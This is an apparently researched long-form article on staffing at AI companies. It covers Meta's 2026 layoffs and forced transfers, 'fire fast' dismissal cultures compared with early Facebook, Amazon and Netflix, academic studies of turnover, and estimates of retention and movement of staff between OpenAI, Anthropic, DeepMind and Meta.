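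Meta notified the employees it dismissed by email early in the morning, local time, and cut engineering and product teams most, according to IBTimes UK's *Meta First Asked Employees to Work From Home*. Severance in the United States was again 16 weeks' pay plus two weeks for each year of service, this time with 18 months of health insurance premiums, according to Quartz (2026). Meta dismissed a disproportionate number of managers, according to RTTNews' *Meta Asks Some AI Employees To Become Managers Again In New Reorganization* (2026).

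Meta explored a second wave of layoffs under an internal plan called Project OT, which would have cut some teams by up to 60 percent and given their work to AI agents, according to *Zuckerberg's plan to replace staff with AI lasted four months* (Stan, 2026). It cancelled this second wave when the agents did less than it had hoped. *Mark Zuckerberg had a bold plan to replace Meta staff with AI* (2026), which draws on internal documents, adds that employees had rebelled. In June Zuckerberg had already admitted mistakes in the restructuring, and Meta had said there would be no more company-wide layoffs that year, according to *Mark Zuckerberg Admits Mistakes During Meta's AI Restructuring* (Ziyauddin, 2026).

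### Drafted into Applied AI

The same restructuring moved almost as many people as it dismissed. In March 2026 Meta set up a unit called Applied AI Engineering to build tools and tests for AI agents that write code. Its head, Maher Saba, first asked for volunteers. A month later he wrote in a memo, quoted in The Standard's *Meta transfers top engineers into new AI tooling team*, that Meta was moving its "strongest talent" into the unit and that "the transfers aren't optional". Meta wanted agents to eventually do most of the building and testing of its products, with people monitoring them.

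The unit grew to about 6,500 engineers and product managers. In a later issue of *The Pulse*, Orosz estimated that infrastructure and product teams lost 20 to 30 percent of their engineers to data labelling at about the time Meta laid off a tenth of its engineers. A team of ten that lost one person to the layoffs and two or three to the transfers would have had six or seven left to run the same systems.

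Many of the draftees hated the new work, which they considered menial. One called the unit "a gulag". Stan's *Inside the revolt at Meta's Applied AI unit* (2026) recounts how an employee hijacked a livestream, open to thousands of staff, to insult a senior executive. That June the chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, conceded in an internal post that leaders had done "an atrocious job explaining the vision". He also wrote that a "boom/bust cycle of hiring" had stranded entire teams, according to RecentlyHeard's *Meta CTO Andrew Bosworth Admits The Company’s AI Reorg Was ‘Atrocious’*, a repost of a WIRED story. He promised to limit managers to about 20 direct reports each, change employees' managers less often, and provide better snacks.

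Bosworth did not apologise for the draft itself, and suggested that moving people quickly had been right. Saba nevertheless gave way on the main complaint and let draftees take other jobs at Meta if they could get them. By the autumn Meta was also asking some people in the unit to return to the management roles it had recently moved them out of.

A forced transfer can have a similar effect to a dismissal. Someone who refuses one has to resign, as the former Meta employee told the BBC, and people who resign don't normally get severance. Under Meta's severance terms, a person with two years' service who quit over a forced transfer would have given up the 20 weeks' pay that a laid-off colleague received. That person would also count as a voluntary departure in turnover figures.

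### How common is "fire fast"?

Few of these cases fit the slogan, which is about dismissing individuals who disappoint.

| Case | Reason given | Aimed at recent hires? | Pay on leaving |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, reviews (one former employee) | Performance | Unknown | Unknown |
| Chai Research | Performance | Yes, in the first three months | 2 to 4 weeks |
| Cognition, buyout | Long hours expected | Yes, three weeks after the takeover | 39 weeks |
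| Scale AI, 2025 | Hired too quickly | Unknown | About two months |
| xAI, 2025 | Specialists wanted | Unknown | Up to 11 weeks |
| Meta, October 2025 | Faster decisions | No, spared many of them | 20 weeks after two years' service |
| Meta, 2026 | Efficiency and AI spending | Unknown | 20 weeks after two years' service |

Chai and Simple AI fit the phrase "hire fast, fire fast" exactly. Scale, xAI and Meta hired fast and then changed their minds about how many people they wanted, or which kind, and many of those who left may have been doing their jobs well. The difference may not matter much to the people who lost their jobs, but it helps predict who will be dismissed next. A good worker can feel fairly safe at a company that dismisses only poor performers, but has little protection at one that abolishes whole teams.

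Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had announced a mass layoff by the end of 2025. A large cut at OpenAI since then is unlikely because in March 2026 it planned to add about 3,500 people by December, though Scale and xAI both dismissed hundreds of people while recruiting for other jobs. No case in the table comes from Anthropic or Google DeepMind.

Individual dismissals are much harder to see from outside, because they rarely produce a memo that somebody can leak. A lab could dismiss a tenth of its new hires within six months, and outsiders might never hear of it. OpenAI's removal of its vesting cliff is weak evidence that it dismisses some staff in their first year. The company would have had little need to reassure new staff if it almost never did so, but the change also helped it compete for recruits.

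"Fire fast" therefore fairly describes some AI startups and perhaps parts of OpenAI, but the evidence doesn't support applying it to the labs as a group.

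## How do AI companies compare with earlier fast-growing technology firms?

Facebook fired Noah Kagan nine months after he joined in 2005. In a 2024 post, quoted in Benzinga's *Facebook's Early Employee Shares Experience Of Working With Meta CEO Mark Zuckerberg*, he summed up the company's approach as "Hire fast, fire faster". Investors now use almost the same words about AI startups. This is one person's account of a company that later did extremely well, so it can't show whether the approach worked, but it does show that much of today's culture dates back about twenty years.

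### Growth and hours

Facebook had about 30 people when Kagan arrived and about 150 near the end of his time there, according to his essay, *Why I got Fired from Facebook (a $100 Million dollar lesson)*. Growing fivefold in nine months was proportionally faster than OpenAI's tripling in a year, but OpenAI added about 2,000 people and Facebook about 120. When Facebook had 30 people, Kagan got most decisions by walking over to Mark Zuckerberg's desk, but by the time it had 150, he needed a meeting of 30 people or an appointment through Zuckerberg's secretary.

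Kagan believes he lost his job because he did not change as the company grew. He was good in the chaos of a tiny company, but his attention wandered once the work turned to large spreadsheets and group planning. French-Owen gave much the same reason for most departures among OpenAI's leaders. Fast growth seems to create this mismatch between people and their jobs whatever the company makes.

In *Reflections on OpenAI*, French-Owen also wrote that OpenAI resembled early Meta, then called Facebook, because it had a hit consumer app, immature infrastructure and a desire to move very quickly. Some of the resemblance came from Meta itself, as many OpenAI engineers had worked there and OpenAI had built its own version of TAO, a Meta data system.

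Long hours in the industry predate both companies. A retired software engineer told Orosz that her generation also worked them in the 1970s, including all-night repairs. She thought today's engineers were working exhausting hours because the technology was new and exciting, as computers had been for her.

Chinese technology companies made such hours a regular schedule, the 72-hour "996" week (9 a.m. to 9 p.m., six days a week). Cognition's expected 80-hour week is eight hours longer. OpenAI and Anthropic staff described sprints with even longer weekly hours, but these end after some weeks.

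The law also differs. China now forbids employers to require 996, and Orosz notes that Europe outlaws such hours too. But an employee in San Francisco who objects to an 80-hour week has little recourse except to look for another job.

Orosz argues that employers in other industries don't demand 80-hour weeks partly because of regulation and unions, but also because people soon take more sick leave, get less done and resign. Long hours also put off good candidates who have children or a long commute. Orosz concedes that young people without families can work these hours for years, and that friendships formed under this pressure can last for decades. Chinese technology companies grew enormously under 996, but so did American companies that never adopted it, so their growth is poor evidence that the schedule helped.

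### Rules for dismissing people

Early Facebook seems to have relied on its leaders' judgement when dismissing staff. Kagan's first boss lost his job on the day Kagan started, and the next one lost his soon afterwards (Kagan's two accounts give different dates for this). Facebook dismissed Kagan himself two months after giving him a promotion and a raise. His boss invited him for coffee, and Matt Cohler, an early Facebook executive, told him he was a "liability". They then took his laptop and phone.

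Kagan had told the website TechCrunch about a Facebook launch in advance, and TechCrunch published the news the night before the feature was ready. He also admits to using Facebook's name to promote himself. He needed a year to get over the depression that followed his firing. After more than two years of running his own business, AppSumo, he decided Facebook had been right to fire him, and he still thinks so.

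Kagan also recalls that Zuckerberg hired only people he would have been happy to work for, and that even customer support was full of Harvard PhDs. This seems inconsistent with "hire fast", and a company that hires so selectively has less to gain from firing quickly. AppSumo pays candidates for a trial before hiring them full-time.

Larger companies turned this judgement into rules. Under forced ranking, or "stack ranking", managers grade employees against one another and must rate some of them lowest, however good the team is. Jack Welch made the system famous at General Electric, which dropped it in the early 2000s. Microsoft dropped it in 2013, according to The Seattle Times. Critics said that the system damaged working relationships, made pay and promotion less fair, and discouraged innovation. Microsoft became far more valuable over the following decade, but it also changed its chief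 executive in early 2014 and moved heavily into cloud computing, so the new review system may have contributed little to that growth.

Under Netflix's "keeper test", which has no quota, managers ask themselves whether they would fight to keep an employee who was about to leave for a similar job elsewhere. If not, Netflix lets the person go with generous severance. Chai's rule is similar, but Chai compares each newcomer with a probable replacement.

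Amazon calls departures it does not mind "unregretted attrition". The Seattle Times saw internal documents from about 2021 that set a target for these departures of 6 percent of office staff a year. Managers scored each person out of 28, using one grade for current work and another for future promise compared with colleagues. Amazon recommended that managers of more than 50 people rate 20 percent "top tier" and 5 percent "least effective".

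At Amazon, people with low ratings received coaching, which their managers had to document. If they did not improve, they entered a programme called Focus, and the company expected 35 percent of those in it to leave. Those who failed Focus moved to a final stage called Pivot, where they could take a buyout or try once more to improve. Those who tried and failed received less severance than the buyout, and less still if they appealed and lost. Cognition, by contrast, offered Windsurf's staff buyouts worth nine months' pay without requiring anyone to fail a performance process first.

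Amazon denies that it has ever stack ranked employees. Its spokesperson said the reviews exist to help people grow, and the training slides told managers not to lower anyone's rating just to fit the curve. But the grade for potential explicitly compared people with one another, and a former manager described changing ratings to meet the targets. A director at Amazon's cloud business called the system stack ranking, which he didn't consider an insult, and said managers faced no penalty for missing the curve.

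Suppose that exactly 5 percent of Amazon's office staff are poor at their jobs, scattered at random among teams. A manager of 60 people who followed the curve would have to name three, but about 42 percent of such teams would have fewer than three poor performers. Managers of those teams would have to mark down someone adequate, so they would feel pressure to fudge their ratings.

The 6 percent target is also hard to reach through the official stages alone. If only 35 percent of people in Focus leave, Amazon would need to put about 17 percent of its office staff through Focus every year, more than three times the share it wanted managers to rate "least effective". Either many better-rated people end up in Focus, or Amazon also counts people who leave by other routes. Fortune (2024) described a memo urging managers who were behind on the goal to place underperformers in Focus. Amazon told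 the magazine that its layoffs had nothing to do with this process.

Managers at Amazon still had percentage goals in October 2025, according to Fortune (2025). Angelo (2026) reported that in January 2026 the company asked corporate staff to list three to five accomplishments that showed their best work.

Chai's failure rate of 25 to 50 percent is much higher than Amazon's 6 percent target, but it applies only once, in an employee's first three months. Amazon's target applies every year, so someone who has done well for ten years can still be at risk if they are the weakest person on a strong team.

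Amazon has also found turnover expensive. In its warehouses, which these office rules do not cover, annual turnover was as high as 150 percent before the pandemic. At that rate, a typical job would last about eight months. According to an internal document obtained by Engadget, departures in the company's consumer field operations cost $8 billion a year, compared with a net profit of $33 billion for all of Amazon in 2021.

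### What happens when a startup changes its employment model

The history of famous companies cannot show whether these practices help, because people rarely study the companies that did the same things and failed. Researchers have therefore looked at large groups of firms. The studies below are observational, so they can link turnover or early hiring to worse results but cannot prove that one causes the other.

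The most relevant to AI companies is over twenty years old. Baron, Hannan and Burton (2001), in *Labor Pains*, studied young technology firms in Silicon Valley, 101 of which supplied usable turnover figures for the years 1991 to 1995. The researchers asked each founder what kind of organisation they had meant to build, and sorted the answers on three points:

- what ties employees to the firm (affection for the company, interesting work or money)
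- how the firm controls their work (through peers, professional standards, formal rules or a boss's direct oversight)
- what it looks for in recruits (present skills, long-term potential or cultural fit)

They then asked the current chief executive the same thing and counted how many of the three answers had changed.

Turnover averaged 13 percent a year. At that rate, a firm keeps 57 percent of a group of employees after four years. At 26 percent it keeps just under 30 percent.

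Firms that had changed their model lost more people. Baron and colleagues put the gap between firms that changed nothing and firms that changed all three answers at 3.9 percentage points, but this seems to be a mistake. Their equation predicts the square root of turnover, and they squared the change without first adding the firm's starting level. Adding it before squaring gives a gap of about 14 points, which is more than the average firm's total turnover. This estimate comes from their simplest equation, but the effect stayed strong when they allowed for firm size, age, industry and changes of chief executive.

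The extra departures came mostly from long-serving staff. Firms that had changed their model had a smaller share of employees who had been there five years or more and a larger share who had joined in the past six months. Among the 54 firms with complete data, higher turnover was also associated with slower revenue growth over the next two years. By the study's equation, a firm on course for $16 million in revenue would reach only about $12 million if its turnover doubled from 13 to 26 percent.

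Baron and colleagues could not tell exactly when a firm changed its employment model, so some firms may have changed it because people were already leaving. They think this unlikely, because some of the changes that went with the most departures, such as a move to strict personal control by the boss, would be strange ways to reduce turnover. A new chief executive also made little difference to turnover unless the employment model changed too. They still called their findings suggestive, partly because founders were describing their original intentions years later.

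*Organizational identities and the hazard of change* (Hannan, Baron and colleagues, 2006) extended the work to survival, stock market listings and valuation. According to a Stanford Graduate School of Business summary (2007), changing the employment model in a firm's first decade did more damage than replacing the founder with an outsider.

AI labs have gone through changes like these. Turnover rose most when firms abandoned a "star" model, in which a company hires elite people for their potential and lets them run their own work, or a "commitment" model, which relies on staff feeling like a family. A research lab is close to the star type. French-Owen described OpenAI as a group of scientists and tinkerers that accidentally made a hugely popular app, then came to want sales to governments and businesses. He noticed that the longest-serving staff still tended to see it as a research lab or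 a charitable project. If the Silicon Valley pattern holds, they are the most likely to leave. The evidence for this is thin, because only one firm in the turnover analysis had moved from the star model to a bureaucratic one.

Windsurf's staff came under a new employment model within weeks. Kim (2020) used US Census data to compare regular hires with employees who joined a company when it bought their startup, and found that the acquired employees left more often. Kim argues that this is because most of them never chose their new employer. Cognition's buyout offer was a sensible response because it gave staff a choice, though a late one.

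### Hiring early and failing more often

Lee and Kim (2024), in *When do startups scale?*, tested the belief that startups should grow as fast as possible before rivals copy them. They used a startup's first job posting for a manager or salesperson as a sign that it had stopped experimenting and started to expand, because they could not observe that change directly. Their data covered 6.3 million postings by more than 38,000 American startups founded after 2010, according to the Strategic Management Society.

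On average, the startups reached that point after four years. Those that reached it within six to twelve months of founding were 20 to 40 percent more likely to fail, Knowledge at Wharton reported. For example, if 30 in 100 ordinary startups failed, 36 to 42 in 100 early hirers would. Lee and Kim found no sign that startups that expanded early were more likely to be sold or listed on the stock market, which might have made up for the risk. The pattern was strongest among platform companies, which connect different groups of users and are the usual example in arguments for expanding quickly.

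Early hirers also ran fewer A/B tests, which compare how different users respond to two versions of a product. Lee and Kim think these startups committed to an idea before knowing whether it worked. That is plausible, but overconfident founders may both hire early and choose worse ideas, in which case hiring later would not save them. Lee has personal reasons to distrust rapid growth, having lost a startup by following investors' advice to pursue it.

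The finding applies better to young AI startups than to OpenAI, which tripled its staff about nine years after its founding, when it already had hundreds of millions of users. It also concerns managers and sales staff, whereas a lab begins by hiring researchers. Lee allows two exceptions to the advice to wait, for founders who want to exploit a trend and sell the company within a couple of years and for markets that only one company can win. Many AI founders would say that both exceptions apply to them, but Lee doubts that many businesses are like that.

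### Turnover and company performance

Hancock, Allen and colleagues (2013), in *Meta-Analytic Review of Employee Turnover as a Predictor of Firm Performance*, pooled 48 samples and found a correlation of −0.03 between turnover and performance. A correlation runs from −1 to 1, and its square gives the share of variation in one quantity that the other accounts for. Turnover therefore accounted for about 0.1 percent of the variation in performance.

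The correlation varied more than the average shows, and for measures of quality and safety it was −0.12. *Collective turnover* (Hancock, Allen and Soelberg, 2016) repeated the analysis with 159 studies and found the strongest links in work that depends on knowledge and relationships.

| Measure of performance (2016) | Correlation with turnover | Share of variation |
|---|---|---|
| All measures together | −0.04 | 0.2% |
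| Financial performance | −0.03 | 0.1% |
| Efficiency | −0.11 | 1.2% |
| Customer satisfaction | −0.15 | 2.3% |
| Service quality | −0.22 | 4.8% |
| Innovation | −0.23 | 5.3% |

Even the figure for innovation is modest, and part of it may reflect the reverse effect, in which inventive people leave companies that have run out of ideas. Many of the studies also cover shops, restaurants, banks, hospitals and factories, where replacing a person is easier than at a lab. Losing experts might therefore harm a lab more than these studies found, but nobody has measured the effect at labs in this way.

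"Fire fast" policies concern dismissals, which another meta-analysis, published by Park and Shaw in 2013, examined separately from resignations. It found no measurable relationship between dismissals and performance, according to The Psychologist, which suggested that the gain from losing poor performers might cancel out the cost of replacing them. The result could also be an average of gains from quick dismissals at employers that hire carelessly and losses at those that hire selectively.

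Supporters of quick dismissal sometimes argue that a company can have too little turnover. Park and Shaw concluded that lower turnover is always better, but in 2016 Hancock and colleagues reported signs of an upside-down U-shaped curve, with the best results at moderate turnover. Their evidence is weak. The effect was tiny, at 0.004, and it was positive, which would normally indicate a line that falls and then flattens out. An upside-down U would have a negative sign.

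Hancock and colleagues also found that turnover rose with other changes in personnel, such as transfers and dismissals. The correlation was 0.35, far stronger than any link between turnover and performance. They suspect that one departure prompts others, because people who see colleagues find new jobs realise that they could too, and have to take on the work left behind. But a company in trouble will also dismiss some people while others resign, which would produce the same correlation even if departures didn't prompt others. Either way, a company that dismisses a tenth of its staff should expect to lose more than a tenth.

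### What is new

Pay has changed the most. Business Insider's *How An Early Facebook Employee Messed Up, Got Fired* reports that Facebook offered Kagan either $60,000 with 0.1 percent of the company or $65,000 with 0.05 percent. He took the larger stake and lost it when Facebook fired him. It would later have been worth about $185 million by Business Insider's estimate, or around $100 million by Kagan's own. Under OpenAI's current policy of vesting without a cliff, someone dismissed after nine months of a four-year award would keep roughly nine forty-eighths of it. Kagan would have kept about $35 million on the higher estimate.

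The shares are also less risky. Kagan's were in a website about a year old, whereas OpenAI's staff receive very large awards in a company that investors already value highly. An OpenAI employee can therefore leave, or lose the job, after a short time and still be rich. This makes long hours and sudden dismissal easier to accept, and gives people less reason to stay.

Baron and colleagues described an "acute shortage" of technical staff in 1990s Silicon Valley, where startups used stock options and agreements not to join a competitor to keep people. AI companies draw on a much smaller pool, at least for the top research jobs, and their rivals recruit faster. According to Benzinga, Zuckerberg has personally emailed researchers at Google DeepMind and offered them jobs without an interview. Google moved just as quickly to recruit Windsurf's leaders.

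Being fired therefore harms a sought-after researcher much less than it harmed Kagan, who spent the next few days on a friend's couch. It is riskier for the company, because a competitor may hire someone who was dismissed by mistake and knows how the company's models work. Few of the annotators xAI dismissed probably had rival companies competing to hire them, so "fire fast" is still hardest on the people with the least bargaining power.

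Mistakes at AI companies can also do more harm to outsiders. Kagan's worst mistake at Facebook spoiled the timing of an announcement, but a flaw that an AI lab misses could help a stranger break into a hospital's computers, affecting patients who may never have used the lab's product. Social networks already had a milder form of this problem, which is why X's cuts to its safety staff caused alarm. Research on turnover measures outcomes that matter to the company itself, such as revenue, survival and customer satisfaction. Quick dismissal could look harmless by all of these measures and still leave people outside the company worse off.

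## How many people leave, and why?

Outsiders have to estimate how many people leave the AI labs, mostly from employees' public profiles on sites such as LinkedIn. The best-known estimates come from SignalFire, an investment firm that tracks the careers of about 650 million people, and Zeki Data, a British company that tracks researchers and engineers. Both find that Anthropic retains staff better than OpenAI, though some of their other numbers are hard to reconcile.

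### Two years after joining

Journalists most often quote retention figures from May 2025. SignalFire (2025) looked at people each company had hired at least two years earlier and measured the share still there at the end of their second year. It was 80 percent at Anthropic, 78 percent at Google DeepMind, 67 percent at OpenAI and 64 percent at Meta.

A two-year figure is easier to compare with ordinary turnover once it is a yearly one. If a company loses the same share *q* of a group each year, the share left after two years is *r* = (1 − *q*)², so

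*q* = 1 − √*r*.

That gives a yearly loss of about 11 percent at Anthropic, 12 percent at DeepMind, 18 percent at OpenAI and 20 percent at Meta. These are averages over the two years, since people leave in bursts, for example just after their first shares vest.

The Anthropic figure is based on very few people. It covers staff who joined between 2021 and early 2023, according to TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*, and Pasricha's *The Hiring Boom at AI Companies* reports that Anthropic had only 85 employees at the start of 2023. In a group of about that size, two more resignations would have put Anthropic level with DeepMind. The gap between Anthropic and OpenAI is more reliable, since closing it would have taken about a dozen more resignations.

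SignalFire warns that people write their own LinkedIn profiles and sometimes get dates wrong or leave them out. Someone fired after six weeks may never list the job, so profiles can overstate retention at companies that "fire fast". Suppose a company hires 100 people, dismisses ten within weeks and loses another 15 over the next two years. It has kept 75 percent of its hires, but if none of the ten lists the job, the profiles show 75 people remaining out of 90, or 83 percent. Profiles also rarely show whether someone resigned or was pushed out.

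SignalFire left out xAI because it was too new, and counted Meta as a whole because Meta's AI division has no separate LinkedIn page. The 64 percent figure for Meta therefore covers advertising engineers and recruiters as well as AI researchers.

The firm's next annual report, SignalFire (2026), covers the labs as a group and gives no retention figure for any of them. So the 80 percent figure that people still cite describes the first hires of a tiny startup. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees on 30 September 2026, according to *Anthropic IPO to mint thousands of millionaires*, a Reuters report in The Business Times on the documents the company filed before listing on the stock market. It had roughly 940 at the end of 2024. Those who stayed will all have been there for at least two years by the end of this year, so a far better estimate should soon be possible.

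### Hires for every departure

*Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) describes a newer analysis by Zeki, which covers 20,900 people at ten companies and uses public information compiled in August 2026. The sample includes research scientists, machine-learning engineers and similar technical staff. It excludes managers, executives, interns and non-technical staff such as salespeople, and it may miss technical staff who keep a low profile.

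By this count, research and engineering staff has grown since 2022 by about 97 percent a year at OpenAI, 152 percent at Anthropic and 27 percent at DeepMind. Zeki also calculated that in 2025 Anthropic hired 22 people for every one who left, OpenAI 5.7 and Meta 3. DeepMind's ratio fell from about 12 in the second quarter of 2023 to roughly 2 in the third quarter of 2026.

A high ratio doesn't show that few people leave. A company of 1,000 that loses 20 people and hires 20 has a ratio of 1, yet almost everybody stayed. Another company of 1,000 could lose 300 people, hire 1,500 and report a ratio of 5. To find out how many left, one has to combine the ratio with growth. Let *S* be the staff at the start of the year, *D* the number who leave, *R* the number hired per departure and *g* the growth rate. The company hires *RD* people and loses *D*, so its net gain is *RD* − *D* = *gS*, and

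*D*/*S* = *g* / (*R* − 1).

This is about 7 percent (1.52/21) of the staff Anthropic began the year with, and about 21 percent (0.97/4.7) for OpenAI.

| | Two-year retention | Yearly loss implied by retention | Growth a year since 2022 | Hires per departure, 2025 | Yearly loss implied by growth and hires |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 11% | 152% | 22 | 7% |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | 12% | 27% | No figure | No estimate |
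| OpenAI | 67% | 18% | 97% | 5.7 | 21% |
| Meta | 64% | 20% | No figure | 3 | No estimate |

The last column is rough because it combines an average growth rate since 2022 with a ratio for 2025 alone. If OpenAI's technical staff grew by 60 percent in 2025 instead of 97, the loss falls to 13 percent. The mismatch can cause large errors, as it does for DeepMind. The formula gives a loss of about 2 percent a year with DeepMind's 2023 ratio of 12, and 27 percent with its 2026 ratio of 2. Growth was almost certainly slower when the ratio was lower, so the true figure for 2026 is probably well below 27 percent.

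Some of the people in the last column were hired in the same year they left. Turnover is usually measured as a share of average staff, which for a company that doubles in a year is about one and a half times its staff at the start of the year. On that basis, OpenAI's 21 percent becomes about 14 percent and Anthropic's 7 percent becomes about 4 percent.

SignalFire has also published hires per departure, and its numbers are very different from Zeki's. In August 2025 it reported 2.68 engineers hired for each one who left at Anthropic, 2.18 at OpenAI, 2.07 at Meta and 1.17 at Google, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s quiet edge in the AI talent war*.

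Anthropic's filing allows a rough check of the two ratios. The company grew by about 4,360 people between the end of 2024 and September 2026. At Zeki's ratio of 22 hires per departure, about 210 people would have left in that time. At SignalFire's ratio of 2.68, about 2,600 would have left, nearly three times the company's headcount at the end of 2024. That would be very surprising at a company where four in five early hires stayed for two years. SignalFire counted only engineers over a single year, so this isn't a strict test, but Anthropic's real ratio is probably a good deal closer to Zeki's.

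Delays in updating profiles could explain some of the difference. The ratio looks too low when new hires haven't yet listed the job, and too high when people who have quit still list it. Both firms still rank Anthropic first, then OpenAI, then Meta, and Google or DeepMind last.

The choice of measure can reverse a company's ranking. SignalFire's retention figures put Meta at the bottom, but three months later the firm named Meta "Best in Show" among the large technology companies because two engineers had joined for each one who left. Semafor reported this in *Meta has best hiring, retention rates among Big Tech, study shows* (2025), a headline that treats hiring and retention as one thing. Semafor also noted that retention at OpenAI and Anthropic is hard to judge because of their small headcounts and short histories.

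### How growth alone makes a company inexperienced

French-Owen wrote in *Reflections on OpenAI* that he was in the top 30 percent of employees by tenure, which allows another estimate of how many people left. If 30 percent of the company's 3,000 people had been there for a year, then 900 of the 1,000 or so people there a year earlier had stayed, and only about 10 percent had left.

The estimate is sensitive to rounding. If OpenAI began that year with 1,100 people, about 18 percent had left. The estimate also leaves out anyone who joined and left within the year, and a company that fires quickly would have more of these people. Still, together with the other estimates, it suggests that OpenAI was losing roughly a tenth to a fifth of its people a year.

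Turnover contributed surprisingly little to how inexperienced the company had become. If headcount grows by a factor of *m* in a year and a share *q* of the original staff leaves, the share of current staff with at least a year's tenure is (1 − *q*)/*m*.

| Growth in a year | Nobody leaves | 10% leave | 20% leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 91% | 82% | 73% |
| Doubling | 50% | 45% | 40% |
| Tripling | 33% | 30% | 27% |

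Doubling departures from 10 to 20 percent of staff lowers the share of experienced staff by only three points at a company that triples in size, but by nine points at one that grows by a tenth. In the extreme case of Anthropic, which seems to lose very few people, growth has been so fast that at most 18 percent of its staff in September 2026 could have been there at the end of 2024, even if nobody had left.

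A lab that hires quickly can have excellent retention and still be full of people who have never seen a previous model launch. Slower hiring would fix this far more quickly than better retention. With turnover, who leaves matters more than how many, since the small group who remember how a system works can shrink fast if a few of them leave together.

### Ordinary technology firms

At twelve large American technology companies, including Alphabet and Meta, about 9 percent of engineers and about 13 percent of sales and design staff leave each year, according to SignalFire. The young Silicon Valley firms that Baron, Hannan and Burton studied in the 1990s lost 13 percent of their staff a year. OpenAI's 18 percent looks high by comparison.

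But the 18 percent describes people in their first two years, and new employees generally leave more often than longer-serving ones. Fast hiring can therefore raise a company's turnover even if people at each level of tenure are no more likely to leave than before. For example, if a company loses 20 percent of its newcomers and 6 percent of its veterans each year, its overall turnover is 9.5 percent when a quarter of its staff are newcomers and 16.5 percent when three-quarters are.

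OpenAI's 67 percent retention among newcomers is slightly better than Meta's 64 percent. Orosz's newsletter, The Pragmatic Engineer, also describes it as consistent with the rest of Big Tech. So OpenAI appears to lose people about as fast as a large technology company would if most of its employees were new, while Anthropic and DeepMind kept their early hires unusually well. There is no comparable figure for xAI, but it cut a third of its annotators in 2025 and may well have the highest turnover of the labs.

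### Where people go

Much of the movement is between labs. In SignalFire's 2025 data, engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than to go the other way. For DeepMind, the ratio was nearly 11 to 1 in Anthropic's favour.

SignalFire doesn't say whether it adjusted for the companies' sizes. According to Pasricha, OpenAI had 770 employees by late 2023 and Anthropic had 300. If people at each company had been equally likely to move to the other, about 2.6 would have gone to Anthropic for every one who went to OpenAI. If SignalFire compared the raw numbers of people who moved, size would explain part of the eightfold gap, but OpenAI employees would still have been about three times as likely to move to Anthropic as Anthropic employees were to move to OpenAI.

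Of the researchers and engineers who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026, a quarter went to Anthropic, 21 percent to Meta and 14 percent to OpenAI, according to Zeki. The other 40 percent went elsewhere, including to startups and universities. Google had paid more than $2 billion to bring in Noam Shazeer, who co-wrote the 2017 paper behind today's language models, and part of the startup Character.AI, but Shazeer left for OpenAI in June 2026. Two days later John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for the protein-prediction system AlphaFold, announced a move to Anthropic, according to Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026).

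Some of the statistics about DeepMind are less dramatic than they look. Nolan reports that 13 of the 29 people named on the AlphaFold2 paper have left. The paper appeared in 2021, so over five years about 11 percent left each year, almost exactly the rate implied by DeepMind's two-year retention. DeepMind also gained more specialists in language models and systems that handle images and sound than it lost. Nolan describes a net loss because these specialists made up 19.2 percent of leavers but only 15.6 percent of joiners. DeepMind was hiring about two people for each one it lost, so for every 100 departures it lost 19 of these specialists and gained about 31.

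Headcounts don't measure whether new hires are as good as the people who left. Hiring two recent graduates probably wouldn't make up for losing Shazeer, for example, so the departure of a few exceptional people might hurt DeepMind more than the change in its headcount suggests.

### Why they leave

No one has surveyed a representative sample of former lab employees about why they left. The evidence consists of public statements, in which people tend to give respectable motives, and anonymous remarks from people who may be guessing at their colleagues' reasons.

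Outsiders most often cite money as the motive. In 2025 Meta offered researchers up to $300 million over four years, much of it available to spend sooner than startup shares, according to *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay*. Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder of the startup Thinking Machines Lab, turned down a Meta package that reportedly included bonuses worth $1.5 billion, then joined Meta a few months later. Other researchers wanted shares in Anthropic or OpenAI before the companies went public. Some also fear their skills will lose value as AI takes over more AI research, so they want to earn as much as they can now, according to Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem*.

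Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has cited the company's retention as evidence that money isn't everything. In summer 2025 he said Anthropic would not match Meta's offers because that would be unfair to equally talented colleagues whom Meta hadn't approached. Some Anthropic employees refused even to talk to Zuckerberg. Amodei said Meta was trying to buy "alignment with the mission", which he said cannot be bought.

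Mission may well have mattered, but staying also turned out to be very profitable. Anthropic was worth $170 billion when Amodei spoke and up to $1.4 trillion when it listed in November 2026. Before dilution from new shares, a $10 million stake in 2025 would have grown to about $80 million. Employees could not have known this, but many presumably expected the price to rise. We therefore can't tell from their choice whether the people who turned Meta down were motivated by the mission, the money or both.

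Google has organised DeepMind more tightly around its Gemini models, and some researchers there complain instead that this has displaced the long-term science they joined to do. One former engineer told Nolan that people who arrived before 2023 thought they were joining a research lab, "and suddenly they were asked to build products for Google". In 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepMind had also made it harder to publish, with a six-month embargo on some sensitive papers about generative AI. DeepMind said at the time that it remained committed to publishing.

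Tom Hurd, Zeki's founder, points out that DeepMind's hiring and retention worsened as these rules tightened. The timing is weak evidence that the rules were the cause, because rivals were also raising their pay in 2025 and DeepMind's published ratios cover only one quarter in 2023 and another in 2026. But the complaint resembles what Baron and colleagues saw in the 1990s, when firms that changed the terms on which people had joined lost their longest-serving staff. That pattern would also explain why many of those leaving DeepMind are veterans.

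Some of those veterans leave to start companies. David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on the Go-playing program AlphaGo, left after nearly 13 years to found Ineffable Intelligence, which raised $1.1 billion in its first funding round. In August 2026 Jeff Dean, who had been at Google for 27 years, left with Sanjay Ghemawat, Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le to start Discovery Loop. Hurd says founders tend to bring friends with them, so one departure can lead to several. Departures are therefore more clustered than a yearly average suggests, and a company can lose a whole research group at once.

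Founding a company can also drive people out. In summer 2026 Lilian Weng left Thinking Machines, which she had co-founded, saying that the role was damaging her health and that she wanted a more focused job. She was the company's fourth co-founder to leave within a year. Days later, according to Axios, The Information reported that she was rejoining OpenAI to work on AI systems that help improve their successors. Weng's complaint seems to have been about running a company, which she could avoid at a large lab, whereas Pham left OpenAI with burnout and planned to stop and recover.

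Fast growth also displaces leaders, even without a quarrel or a rival offer. If French-Owen is right that growth explains most departures among OpenAI's leaders, a lab that triples in size will lose some leaders however well it treats them.

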